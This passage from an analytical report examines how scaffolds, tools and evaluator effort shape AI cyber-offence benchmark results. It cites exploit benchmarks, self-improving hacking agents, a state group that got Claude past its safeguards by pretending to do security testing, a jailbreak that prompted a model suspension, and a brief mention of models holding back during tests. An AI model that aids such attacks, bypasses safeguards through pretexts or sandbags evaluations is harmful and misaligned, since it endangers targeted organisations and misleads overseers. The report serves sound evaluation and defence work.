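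But neither benchmark compares these agents with a specialised scaffold, so they only give results for plain ones. The *ExploitGym* researchers acknowledge that they supplied no tools for analysing or exploiting vulnerabilities, and that such tools might raise the success rates.

The same gap limits two earlier results for Claude Mythos Preview: its success in AISI's 32-step simulated attack and the flaws it found for Anthropic from a simple request. Both are evidence against the idea that every strong hacking result depends on elaborate instructions, but neither shows how much more the model would have achieved in a scaffold like Incalmo.

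Claude Code and Codex are also far from minimal scaffolds, although neither was built for these tasks. Lee and colleagues did not modify the agents' software, but their prompt named the source files to examine, the type of flaw and the kind of crash to produce, and it set out a workflow from exploring the code to writing a report. GPT-5.5 may no longer need this workflow, but Lee and colleagues did not report a run without it.

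*ExploitGym* offers some evidence that strong models depend less on the information they receive. Mythos Preview captured the flag in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a flaw other than the one described, so these did not count as successes. GPT-5.5 did the same in 90 of the 210 tasks where it captured the flag. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one it had been given. Less often, it abandoned the described flaw as unusable and looked elsewhere in the program.

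Newer models don't always need less help. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than Opus 4.6, and in the recorded runs it often gave up early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited. The researchers had also run it at a slightly lower reasoning setting. METR might call many of these failures spurious, and a general instruction to keep trying might have fixed some of them. A specialised scaffold with such an instruction could therefore have a larger advantage with Opus 4.7 than with Opus 4.6.

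The best direct evidence that hand-built scaffolding helps less as models improve is still Galea Curmi and Wilde's finding that an engineered prompt helped their weakest model a great deal and GPT-5.5 hardly at all. The prompt supplied a map of function calls, and a strong model with access to the source code can probably work out much of that map itself.

### Windows programs without source code

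Most commercial software comes only as machine code, where the evidence is less favourable to general agents. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) tested agents on commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) programs of this kind, using 20 components of Windows services with 379 functions that another program can call. Of these functions, 64 contained memory flaws that appear when two requests arrive almost simultaneously.

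The researchers built a specialised agent called SLYP. It uses the same basic ReAct loop as general coding agents, but they added notes that are kept when the conversation gets too long and checks that stop the agent from finishing without doing the work. It also has 33 tools in three groups. The first group turns machine code back into something like source code and traces how functions connect. The second looks up how to contact each Windows service. The third compiles an attack, runs it on a live Windows machine and reports what happened in a debugger. The agent framework has 19,900 lines of code and the tools have another 8,700.

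The general agents came fairly close to SLYP at finding flaws. SLYP found all 64 vulnerable functions with both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Codex found 61 with GPT-5.4 and a basic set of tools for reading machine code, while Claude Code found 49 with Opus 4.6. With SLYP's tools, Codex found 64 and Claude Code found 62. These totals use each agent's best of three runs on every component, which inflates all of them. The list of 64 includes only flaws that one of the three agents or an outside researcher had found, so SLYP may have missed others.

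The difference was much larger when the agents had to crash the service to prove that a flaw was real. The researchers grouped the flaws into 40 cases for this test.

| Set-up | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| General agent, basic tools for reading code | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| General agent, with a tool to compile and run attacks | 13 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| General agent, with all of SLYP's tools | 22 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
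| SLYP, basic tools for reading code | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| SLYP, with a tool to compile and run attacks | 11 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| SLYP, with all its tools | 23 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

The zeros in the first row are weak evidence of the models' ability, because these agents had to write each attack without running it or seeing any errors. Most human experts would fail under those conditions too. The second row is the fairer baseline, since a plain agent in an ordinary hacking test can run its own code. Compared with that row, the remaining tools added nine cases with GPT-5.4 and 13 with Opus 4.6.

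The specialised loop added almost nothing to the number of verified cases. With the same tools, SLYP verified only one more case than Codex and one more than Claude Code, a difference well within chance. The loop did save money with Opus 4.6, using 7.7 million tokens per case compared with Claude Code's 13.4 million. It may also have helped find flaws, since SLYP without its extra tools found 59 vulnerable functions with Opus 4.6, ten more than Claude Code.

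In these results, general coding agents have largely caught up with the hand-built loop, but the tools still make a large difference. People often call both the loop and the tools "the scaffold".

The tools also seem to have helped the stronger models more. With all its tools, SLYP verified only five of the 40 cases using Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, so the tools added at most five. With Opus 4.6, they raised the total from 1 to 27. If scaffolds compensated for weakness, the weaker model should have gained more, but a model can benefit from a debugger only if it understands the output. Naptime similarly helped GPT-4 Turbo a lot in 2024 but hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo.

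So a tool may at first help more as models improve, and help less only later, once models can do without it. But Haiku and Opus differ in size and come from the same period, so a test with several generations of large models would be more convincing.

Lee and colleagues designed the tools around Windows services, so the tools may be fitted to that target. One group, which looks up how to contact a service, is useless for anything else. But when the researchers moved to the Windows kernel, they dropped that group, changed the prompts and kept the other 19 tools as they were. SLYP then found eight flaws in the kernel, so most of the tools are evidently useful beyond the 20 components in the test.

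### Supplied knowledge and smaller models

Attackers often need to exploit several flaws in a row. One might give them a password, for example, and the next might let a logged-in user run code. In *CHAINAGENT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a specialised agent that looks for such chains in PHP web applications. The agent works backwards from the attacker's goal. For each flaw, it records what an attacker needs to exploit it and what the attacker gains, then searches the code for something that would supply whatever is still missing. The researchers also gave it a guide to likely combinations, which they drew from 386 real attack chains.

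They compared it with Codex on 15 applications, using the same three lightweight models in both.

| Model | Real flaws found by Codex | Real flaws found by ChainAgent |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46 | 124 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 58 | 136 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 121 | 132 |

ChainAgent, the specialised scaffold, found about the same number of flaws with every model, while the results for Codex varied widely. With Qwen, the model that did best in Codex, ChainAgent found only 11 more flaws than Codex did. This fits the prediction that a more capable model needs less help, although three models from different companies are a small sample.

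However, ChainAgent identified at least 2.4 times as many correct links between flaws on the way to the attacker's goal as Codex did with the same model. With DeepSeek, it identified 185 links to Codex's 42. So Qwen could find flaws without much help, but it still benefited from a scaffold that tracked how they fit together.

ChainAgent's ablations, all with DeepSeek, suggest that the planning workflow it imposed was more valuable to that model than any other part of the scaffold, including the guide. The number of correct links fell from 185 to 120 without the guide's advice on vulnerabilities, and to 152 without its advice on ordinary features that attackers can misuse. It fell to 13 when the agent had to find all the flaws before planning any chains, and to 12 without the explicit records of what each flaw requires and provides.

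Wang and colleagues did not run ChainAgent on a frontier model. A stronger model might keep similar records without being told to, perhaps in a file, and then much of the advantage would disappear. The guide may also fit the test too well. It is based on public attacks, and some of these could have been on the same applications, several of which are very popular.

In *BypassGym*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of supplied knowledge with a benchmark that measures whether an agent can get a program past the security software on a Windows computer. They varied how much of a written collection of public techniques the agent received and kept the model, task and number of attempts the same. The collection helped by giving the agents workable strategies.

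Yuan and colleagues also varied the general coding agent and found that the best one depended on the model. More reasoning effort did not reliably improve the results. Detailed reports of what had gone wrong helped agents revise failed attempts, but a bare pass or fail did not. This agrees with the Windows study, where the agents verified almost no flaws until they could see the results of their attacks. BypassGym shows that supplied knowledge still helps some current models, but it tested only five lightweight ones, so it does not show whether the best models need that knowledge.

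### Longer runs

Newer models can also make better use of a large budget. AISI studied this with Irregular, which tests the security of AI models. Each ran some of its private hacking tasks on models released in November 2025 and on earlier ones. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in such tests. The older models also improved with more tokens but levelled off sooner.

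In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, so a test that stopped at 2 million would miss most of what the model could do. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points.

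The extra tokens help only if the agent can keep track of a long run, which produces more text than a model can read at once. AISI therefore used a compaction tool, which let the models retain more of their history within a fixed amount of text. SLYP similarly replaces older parts of the record with a summary and saves important findings in a file. A plain loop without such a feature would eventually exceed the model's text limit, however good the model was.

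The improvement therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and AISI says it "cannot precisely quantify" how much each contributed. Because older models gained less in the same type of scaffold, AISI concludes that the ability to use a large budget depends at least partly on the model. To learn whether the scaffold's contribution has changed, AISI would also have to run both generations without compaction. If removing compaction hurt the newer models much more than the older ones, its benefit would have grown as models improved.

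*ExploitGym* shows a similar difference between two models in the same scaffold. With a six-hour limit, Claude Opus 4.6 had 15 successes after two hours and 16 at the end, while Claude Mythos Preview went from 127 to 204 and was still improving. Mythos Preview had reached 157 within two hours in the main test, so results can differ considerably between runs. Claude Code automatically compacts long conversations, and without that feature Mythos Preview might have gained much less from the extra four hours.

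A bigger budget can also hide the advantage of a specialised scaffold. Suppose a tool in the scaffold lets an agent finish a task with 2 million tokens, while an agent without it needs 20 million. The tool appears essential with a cap of 10 million tokens, but both agents succeed with a cap of 50 million. Comparing them at several budgets would show that the tool saves tokens but adds no new ability.

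Outside hacking, a result from September 2026 suggests that scaffolds can still matter a lot for the strongest models. The ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small video games described earlier. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's context-management features. This 37-point difference is larger than the total gain METR measured from its scaffold work on GPT-4.

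This result covers only one model, so it doesn't show whether the advantage is growing or shrinking. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that a good enough model makes scaffolds unimportant. The same harness might help a rival's model less, since OpenAI designed the harness's main features and may have trained Astra to use them.

### What a better model can replace

A scaffold's contribution is most likely to fade if the model can do the same thing itself with the information it already has. The clearest case is output formatting, which GPT-4o still needed help with in Palisade's 2024 tests. On SEC-bench Pro, GPT-5.5 averaged between 173 and 297 tool calls per task, depending on the target, and it could hardly have solved 201 tasks if it had often got the format wrong.

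Simple planning hints will probably become less useful too. A strong model doesn't need to be told to explore the code before writing an attack. Nor does it need to be given information it can find by reading, which would explain why a map of function calls hardly helped GPT-5.5. The decline may be uneven, though. Opus 4.7 tended to stop early, which shows that a new model can need a reminder that the previous one didn't. ChainAgent's backward search shows that detailed workflows can still be very useful to small models. Elaborate workflows may help larger models as well, since AgentFlow's gains with Opus 4.6 came partly from how it arranged several agents.

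Specialist tools are more likely to stay useful as models improve if they provide something that more reasoning can't. To learn what its attack did inside a Windows service, for example, a model needs a machine to run the attack on and a debugger to report the result. SLYP's tools for reading machine code also depend on IDA Pro, a commercial program that a plain agent would not normally have.

Even this advantage could shrink if models start building their own tools. A coding agent could write something like SLYP's 8,700 lines of tool code, given enough time and access to the target. The agents in *ExploitGym* could already download standard software packages, and GPT-5.4 wrote many small test programs during its successful attack on V8. Building a tool during the run uses tokens and time, so a ready-made one would still help when either is limited. Somebody would also still have to provide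 access to commercial software and special equipment.

Context management also seems likely to remain useful, because models that can work for longer accumulate more context. But evaluators may no longer have to build it themselves. Codex and Claude Code already include compaction, and OpenAI designed the features that helped Astra. The scaffold's contribution to the score can then stay large while the evaluators' contribution shrinks. A later model may also manage its memory without outside software, and people would then credit the same improvement to the model.

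The prediction therefore seems to hold for general advice and hand-built loops, at least with the strongest models and software whose source code is public. For tasks that need special tools, the Windows study suggests a plain agent can still miss about half of what the same model could do with better tools. As of late 2026, none of these studies has tested two generations of frontier models in both plain and specialised scaffolds on the same hacking tasks, so nobody has measured how quickly the advantage is changing.

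## Whether attackers would have the same scaffold

In the Windows study, specialised tools doubled the number of flaws that Claude Code could prove with Claude Opus 4.6, from 13 to 26. The risk of real attacks depends partly on who else could get tools like these. The higher figure reflects the risk from almost anyone if a beginner could download them, but only the risk from a few specialists if nobody else could build them.

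Such cases can be judged against the attacker-available scaffold, which is the help a particular attacker could have. If that attacker could have the same help as the evaluator gave, it counts towards the risk from that attacker. A free debugger counts for nearly every attacker, while a hint from the answer key counts for none, because nobody attacking an unfamiliar program has an answer key. This rule covers improvements people make to an agent, not the separate danger of a model that holds back during tests.

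### One score, three attackers

Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of simulated attacks using a private scaffold that a team of specialists spent three months building, and 20% using a public coding agent with plain prompts.

| Attacker | Likely scaffold | How to read the 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with public tools | A public coding agent and free hacking tools | Too high for now, with 20% a better estimate |
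| Skilled criminal group | Public tools and some code of its own | Within reach if the group can spend months on it |
| State team | Private tools, stored exploits and many specialists | A lower bound |

A report that gives only the 60% figure would lead readers to overestimate the threat from novices and perhaps underestimate the threat from states. Even with the same scaffold, a novice with an ordinary account would face the filters that OpenAI turned off for the *ExploitGym* tests.

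RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* gives some idea of what the novice in the first row can do. The researchers ran Claude Code with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models on a set of CTF challenges, and it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Their prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck. Novices and fairly technical users working with 2025 chatbots had been unable to solve some of these challenges. The evaluators added so little that a novice should be able to get the same result, at least on challenges of this kind.

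Outside hacking, some evaluators now deliberately choose public scaffolds. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, researchers run Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, adding only a tool for operating a computer's screen, because they want a set-up close to the one people use at work. A hacking test built the same way would give a good estimate for the first row of the table but a poor one for the third.

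Security companies are already building their own scaffolds. CyberScoop reports that Cato Networks paired its own tool with GPT-5.5 and a cybersecurity version of that model, and that other companies are building similar platforms. A criminal group with good programmers could presumably do the same.

### Eight GPU-hours of self-improvement

Even a novice can start with a public scaffold and let the agent improve itself. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, the 2025 study by Wei and colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere, measured how much an attacker could gain this way for very little money. The researchers used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model that anyone can download, in an existing scaffold for CTF tasks. They tried five ways of improving the agent:

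- They let it attempt each task again from the start.
- They allowed more turns in each attempt.
- After each failure, they had the model read the record of the attempt and add advice to its own prompt for the next one.
- They fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts.
- They had the model redesign its workflow, using the scores of earlier designs as a guide.

The tasks came from InterCode-CTF. The researchers dropped ten that no agent could solve and divided the other 90 into 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks, with a similar mix of difficulty in each. Fine-tuning and workflow redesign used only the development tasks, so the test tasks were held out for those two methods. The other three methods worked directly on each test task. An attacker who can retry a target would do the same, though in an ordinary benchmark this would count as fitting to the test set.

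The budget was eight hours on one Nvidia H100 AI chip, at a cost of under $36. The paper reports a relative gain of more than 40% over the baseline. The original agent solved 58% of the 36 test tasks, or about 21, on a single attempt. After ten rounds of rewriting its prompt, it solved 81%, or about 29, a gain of about 23 percentage points.

Most of that gain seems to come from repeated attempts. After ten attempts, the agent left an average of 7.0 tasks unsolved with an unchanged prompt and 6.7 when it rewrote its prompt after each failure. Rewriting helped more early on, with averages of 8.9 and 8.0 after five attempts. The researchers conclude that prompt rewriting carries the highest risk of the five methods, but on these figures it does only slightly better than retrying with the same prompt.

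The two methods that used the development tasks helped less. The redesigned workflow reduced the average number of failures on the test tasks from 16.2 to 13.2, a gain of about eight points. The researchers report that fine-tuning on just 33 successful attempts improved the agent's test scores, but by their own count, failures rose slightly, from 16.2 to 16.8.

### Why the study excluded outside knowledge

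Wei and colleagues barred the agent from using a stronger model, a web search or advice from a person, because outside knowledge would make it unclear whether the model had contributed to the risk at all. They connect this to law. American courts may ask whether a developer could have foreseen how people would modify a model, and a gain that needs only the model, a scaffold and $36 is easy to foresee. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed would have covered versions that others had fine-tuned within a set computing limit.

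The exclusion also makes the result more relevant to unskilled attackers, who have little knowledge to add, but it understates what skilled attackers could do. The researchers point out that a real adversary could add web browsing, or read the failed runs and fix the prompt by hand, as Palisade did on the same benchmark.

The model still had expert human help in improving itself. Other researchers had designed the original scaffold for CTF tasks, and Wei and colleagues wrote the instructions for revising it, including a list of coding mistakes to avoid. Under the attacker-available rule, this help counts towards the risk because the researchers have published their code and a novice can copy it.

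### Targets that reset

The largest gains depend on a target that the attacker can reset. Wei and colleagues call a target stateful if it keeps the effects of earlier attempts, as when a login page locks an account after several wrong passwords or a website blocks an address after a suspicious request. A program file on the attacker's own computer is not stateful, because the attacker can start again from an identical copy as often as the compute budget allows. With attempts of 20 turns each, eight GPU-hours were enough for up to 33 attempts at the test tasks.

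If a target resets, the relevant figure is the agent's success rate over many attempts, which in this study was about 81% after ten. When only one try is possible, the single-attempt rate matters instead, and that was 58% before any improvement. An attacker with only one try has to improve the agent beforehand, on other tasks. Fine-tuning and workflow redesign are useful for this, but in the study they used up much of the budget for a modest gain.

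Attackers can sometimes turn the second kind of target into the first. If a company runs a known version of some public software, an attacker can install the same version and practise on it. Wei and colleagues suggest that an attacker could gather information about a victim's system and build a copy to use as a development set. The copy will lack the company's passwords, settings and alarms, so an attack that works on it may still fail against the company, but the attacker can make most of their mistakes in private.

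Resetting is much less useful if the attacker can't tell when an attempt has worked. Wei and colleagues argue that hacking usually gives a clear signal, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't. This is true of the final result, but a failed attempt may produce only a dropped connection, with no sign of what went wrong.

### A scaffold rewritten for each target

*CyberEvolver* describes a system meant to learn from such uninformative failures. It starts with a deliberately minimal agent. After each failed attempt, the model summarises the record, diagnoses the likely causes and estimates how close the agent came to succeeding. It then rewrites the scaffold, including the general strategy, the instructions for using the command line, how the agent sees the results of its commands and a library of hacking guides. The system makes several variants, keeps the most promising and repeats the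 process, with at most 16 attempts per target.

The researchers tested it with four models on CTF challenges, simulated penetration tests and the web applications of CVE-Bench. On average across these tests, it solved 13.6 percentage points more of the targets than the unchanged agent did in 16 attempts. It also used 17.5% fewer tokens. In one CTF challenge, which only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams had solved, the original agent used its whole budget trying to forge a login cookie. After three rounds of revision, the agent found that the site's replies leaked information, used them to recover the administrator's credentials and finished in 18 steps.

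Much of the skill here is the model's, because it diagnosed its own failures and wrote the changes. But people decided which parts of the scaffold it could change, wrote the prompts for diagnosing failures and set a six-part template for the hacking guides. The researchers also gave the same model the same number of attempts with ACE, an earlier self-improvement method in which the model only revises a written playbook. Comparing the two methods is one way to see how much the researchers' design mattered.

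| Test, all with Kimi K2.5 and 16 attempts | Unchanged agent | ACE, one playbook per target | CyberEvolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF challenges | 39.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% |
| AutoPenBench, simulated penetration tests | 60.6% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| CVE-Bench, zero-day | 20.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |

CyberEvolver outscores ACE by 10 to 18 points. The model did the revising in both cases, so this lead mostly reflects how well the researchers designed the procedure, along with some luck on the two smaller tests, where the lead is six tasks on one and four on the other. A self-revising agent's score is therefore still partly due to its engineers, who supply a method for finding the missing knowledge instead of the knowledge itself.

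The paper also reports an average lead of 14.0 points over the best human-designed agent for each benchmark. Those agents had only four attempts per task, while CyberEvolver had 16. The researchers reply that extra attempts add little to a fixed scaffold, and their own unchanged agent gained an average of only 1.4 points with 16 attempts instead of four. That is a reasonable defence, although the gain with one model was more than five points on CVE-Bench's one-day tasks.

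CyberEvolver fits its scaffold to each target, and the researchers did not study whether a scaffold evolved on one target helps with another. An attacker needs the scaffold to work only on the target at hand, so the objection about fitting is much weaker here, provided the attacker can reset the target 16 times. The researchers have also released the system, so an attacker who can run it benefits from their design skill without needing the same skill.

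### What outsiders build

A laboratory can only guess what other people would build around a model. In 2025, Palisade Research tried a more direct approach, which it called crowdsourced elicitation. It opened two hacking competitions to AI agents, one with about 400 teams and one with about 8,000, and let outsiders use any scaffold. AI teams finished in the top 5% of the first and the top 10% of the second, and the prizes totaled $7,500.

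This is a cheap way to sample the scaffolds that capable outsiders can build with their own time and money. Because the teams had to finish their agents before they saw most of the challenges, they had less chance to fit them to the answers than Palisade had on InterCode-CTF. The main weakness is that criminals and intelligence agencies are unlikely to reveal their best tools for a share of $7,500, so the results are better evidence about a moderately skilled group than about a state. Quoting only the best team's result also brings back the selection problem, unless an attacker could obtain and run every team's agent.

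Evidence from real attacks is much rarer. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, and believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The group had built its own framework around the model, which divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to copies of Claude and connected those copies to hacking tools, most of them ordinary open-source software. The operators got round Claude's safeguards by pretending to do legitimate security testing.

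Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at only a few important decisions in each campaign. That estimate covers work done during the attacks but leaves out building the framework, just as a count of commands in a benchmark leaves out the evaluators' work on the scaffold. Anthropic did not publish the framework, so outsiders can't test how Claude would have done without it.

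The case shows that some attackers will build a scaffold if they need one, so a low score with a plain agent is no reason to dismiss the risk from a state. Most of the tools were free, which suggests that a secret stock of exploits was not the main expense, and a criminal group with good programmers might manage something similar. The operators still supplied some expert judgement during the attacks, because Claude sometimes reported finding credentials that did not work and they had to check them.

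### The suspension of two Anthropic models

The question of what attackers already had became a government policy issue in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer.

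According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that the cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model identified a few minor, known flaws, which the company said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

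Other accounts make the jailbreak sound more serious. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary for security professionals, attributes the discovery to researchers at Amazon and says the model also wrote code to exploit the flaws. But it adds that several less capable models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced both the findings and the exploits in Anthropic's tests.

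The government lifted the order on 30 June. Riegler and colleagues report that by then, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable 5's safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also accepted conditions, such as reporting malicious activity. It had trained a new filter, which Resilient Cyber says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

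Anthropic's main argument was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. This is the right kind of argument, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer, and whether smaller models can do the same thing depends on how testers set them up, as it did in AISLE's test on a single FreeBSD function. Claude Haiku 4.5's result is strong evidence that the jailbreak added little if Anthropic gave the model the same codebase and the same simple request, but much weaker evidence if a specialist first narrowed the code to the right file.

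### A severity scale that compares with public tools

After the suspension, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating such jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on it. The rating combines four scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, and breadth is how many kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponization is how easily attackers could turn the jailbreak into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily they could learn the technique.

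If the capability gain is zero, the whole rating is zero, however easy the jailbreak is to find and use. As Riegler and colleagues describe the draft, the gain is zero when a public tool produces an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert input.

These conditions rule out the two easiest ways to make the comparison unfair. Suppose a jailbroken model finds a flaw in a large codebase while running in a coding agent. To bring the rating to zero, a public model would have to find the same flaw in a comparable coding agent after a comparable request. A sceptic could not do so by showing that the public model finds it in a scaffold that took months to build, or after an expert has pointed to the right function.

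The same conditions would make comparisons of hacking scores more reliable in general. To claim that a new model adds nothing to what attackers can do, an evaluator should run the old model in the same scaffold with the same information. The draft also gives a jailbreak a lower rating for capability gain when it produces many false results that an expert has to sort through, because the attacker is then supplying the judgement. Under that rule, AISLE's models would lose points for their false alarms.

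Riegler and colleagues provide evidence that a successful jailbreak should be counted separately from a gain in capability. They made 225 automated attacks on each of two older models, asking for help with explosives, phishing and hacking. An automated judge rated 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but one of the researchers read those answers and found no usable harmful content in any of them. Counting jailbreaks would therefore have greatly overstated what an attacker gained from that model. For GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 60.9% and the researcher's was 45.8%. Only one person checked the answers and kept no record of each decision, but three automated graders using a published standard also found GPT-4o much more harmful than Claude Sonnet 4.

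The draft still doesn't settle whose use of existing tools should be the baseline. An expert with public tools may already be able to do everything a jailbroken model can, so the jailbreak adds nothing for the expert, though it may help a novice with the same tools a lot. Because the draft excludes additional expert input from the comparison, such a jailbreak would not automatically rate zero. But Anthropic reserves the top score on this axis for outputs that reach expert level or greatly speed up experts, and the scale then combines all the scores into one rating. A government worried mainly about amateurs might reasonably want a different rating for the same jailbreak than one worried mainly about rival states.

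Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies whose models are being rated should not own the scale. Its author would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards, but is a founding member of OWASP's own project to score AI vulnerabilities. The commentary also applies the system view to jailbreaks, arguing that their severity depends on what the model can reach. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with control over a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

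### When expert work becomes a public tool

The tools available to attackers change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it that month would have rated highly, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

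Anthropic uses a similar baseline for Fable 5's filters. It aims to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. When those models can find a flaw, Anthropic considers finding it mostly useful to defenders. As public models and scaffolds improve, more of the flaws Fable 5 can find will fall into the second group.

Publishing a scaffold also changes the baseline. In the example of the three attackers, the specialists' scaffold was private, so the 60% overstated the risk from novices. If the specialists publish it, the 60% may apply to novices the next day, even though the model and the test haven't changed. Researchers have good reasons to publish, since others can't check a result without the code. CyberEvolver, Palisade's agent and the open release of Incalmo all make expert work available this way.

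A scaffold that was expensive to develop can be cheap to copy once it is published. AgentFlow's search on Chrome used far more computing than a novice could afford. But most of that cost went into finding a good scaffold and running it on Chrome, and someone with the finished design could skip the search. A novice may still fail to install a published tool, lack the money to run it on a large target, or need an exploit that the published version doesn't include.

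If evaluators measure risk only by what a new model or jailbreak adds, their ratings can fall as the danger rises. When a strong scaffold becomes public, attackers can do more with the models they already have, which puts ordinary companies at greater risk. The next jailbreak may then get a lower rating because it adds less to what attackers can already do with public tools. A rating of zero means only that the jailbreak adds no risk beyond what already exists.

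Small improvements to public tools can also add up without anyone rating them as serious. Suppose public tools let a novice complete 20% of a set of simulated attacks, and each of the next ten releases adds four percentage points. Every release looks minor compared with the tools available the day before, but after the tenth, the novice completes 60%, the same share as the specialists did with their private scaffold. To notice the total gain, evaluators would have to compare each new release with the tools available on a fixed date as well as with the latest ones.

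## How to measure and report what the evaluators added

To compare this year's hacking agents with last year's, an evaluator needs to know how much human work went into each. Published reports seldom give enough information to tell. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a standard way to describe evaluations, found that most existing reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds and the access they had to the model. AISI researchers note in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would help.

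### What current guidance asks for

AISI published its elicitation protocol, a checklist for experiments, in July 2025. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power. With effects that large, readers could easily mistake a difference in effort between two teams for a difference between two models.

Much of the checklist is ordinary experimental design. Researchers choose a baseline, the set-up they compare every change against. In a hacking test this would usually be a plain agent with the same tasks and budget, since a scaffold that also gets five times as many tokens may score higher just because of the extra tokens. They choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study, a small trial that can expose a broken tool before an expensive run. They also guard against data leakage, which here means information from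 the test tasks reaching the people or programs that revise the agent.

AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Outsiders could use the same record to judge how much selection may have inflated a reported score. A reader who knows that a team tried 20 scaffolds can allow for the possibility that the best one scored well partly by luck.

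Other parts of the checklist aim to raise the score. Researchers fix egregious failures, make sure the model has suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that might help. Nobody can try every prompt, so two teams could both follow this advice and do very different amounts of work. AISI accepts that the more creative side of elicitation has no settled rules yet.

AISI also wants elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A single team could do this by testing at several stages, for example first with a public agent and a plain prompt, then after an ordinary programmer has worked on the setup for a week, and again after specialists have finished. Reporting all three scores would be more useful than reporting only the last.

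The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) has stricter rules on record-keeping. The network, whose ten members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, asks evaluators to log every change they make to a prompt or setting, with the reason and the effect, and to list the settings they discarded.

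It also recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70 to 80% of the total for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final score. The network counts tuning on the final tasks among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

These proportions don't suit small hacking tests. A benchmark of 40 tasks would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score, and if an agent solved 6 of 12, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 25% and 75%. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. With so few tasks, it would make sense to tune on one benchmark and test on another, or to hold back a larger share, as the Princeton study did with 36 of its 90 InterCode tasks.

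The network's guidance does not cover agent tests, although it says many of the same practices apply to them. AISI says the network's next best practices will give particular attention to agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidelines in January 2026 that do cover agents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes them as voluntary and preliminary, with sections on setting objectives, running the test and reporting the results.

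*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflict of interest. It also recommends a confidence interval with almost every score. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74% to 89%, which may overlap with the interval of another model that scored 87.

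Some researchers are also trying to make records easy to compare by computer. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a shared file format with four blocks, covering who produced a result and how, which model they tested, the settings, and how to interpret the score. The first block might have room for the human work behind a scaffold, but IBM Research doesn't mention that work. The network and ISED also don't ask evaluators to report how many hours they spent on the agent or how skilled they were.

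### Testing where the skill came from

Evaluators can measure how much their work affected a result, which a record of that work doesn't show, by running the agent on held-out tasks, removing the human-made components, replacing the model with something simpler, and having an independent team rebuild the scaffold.

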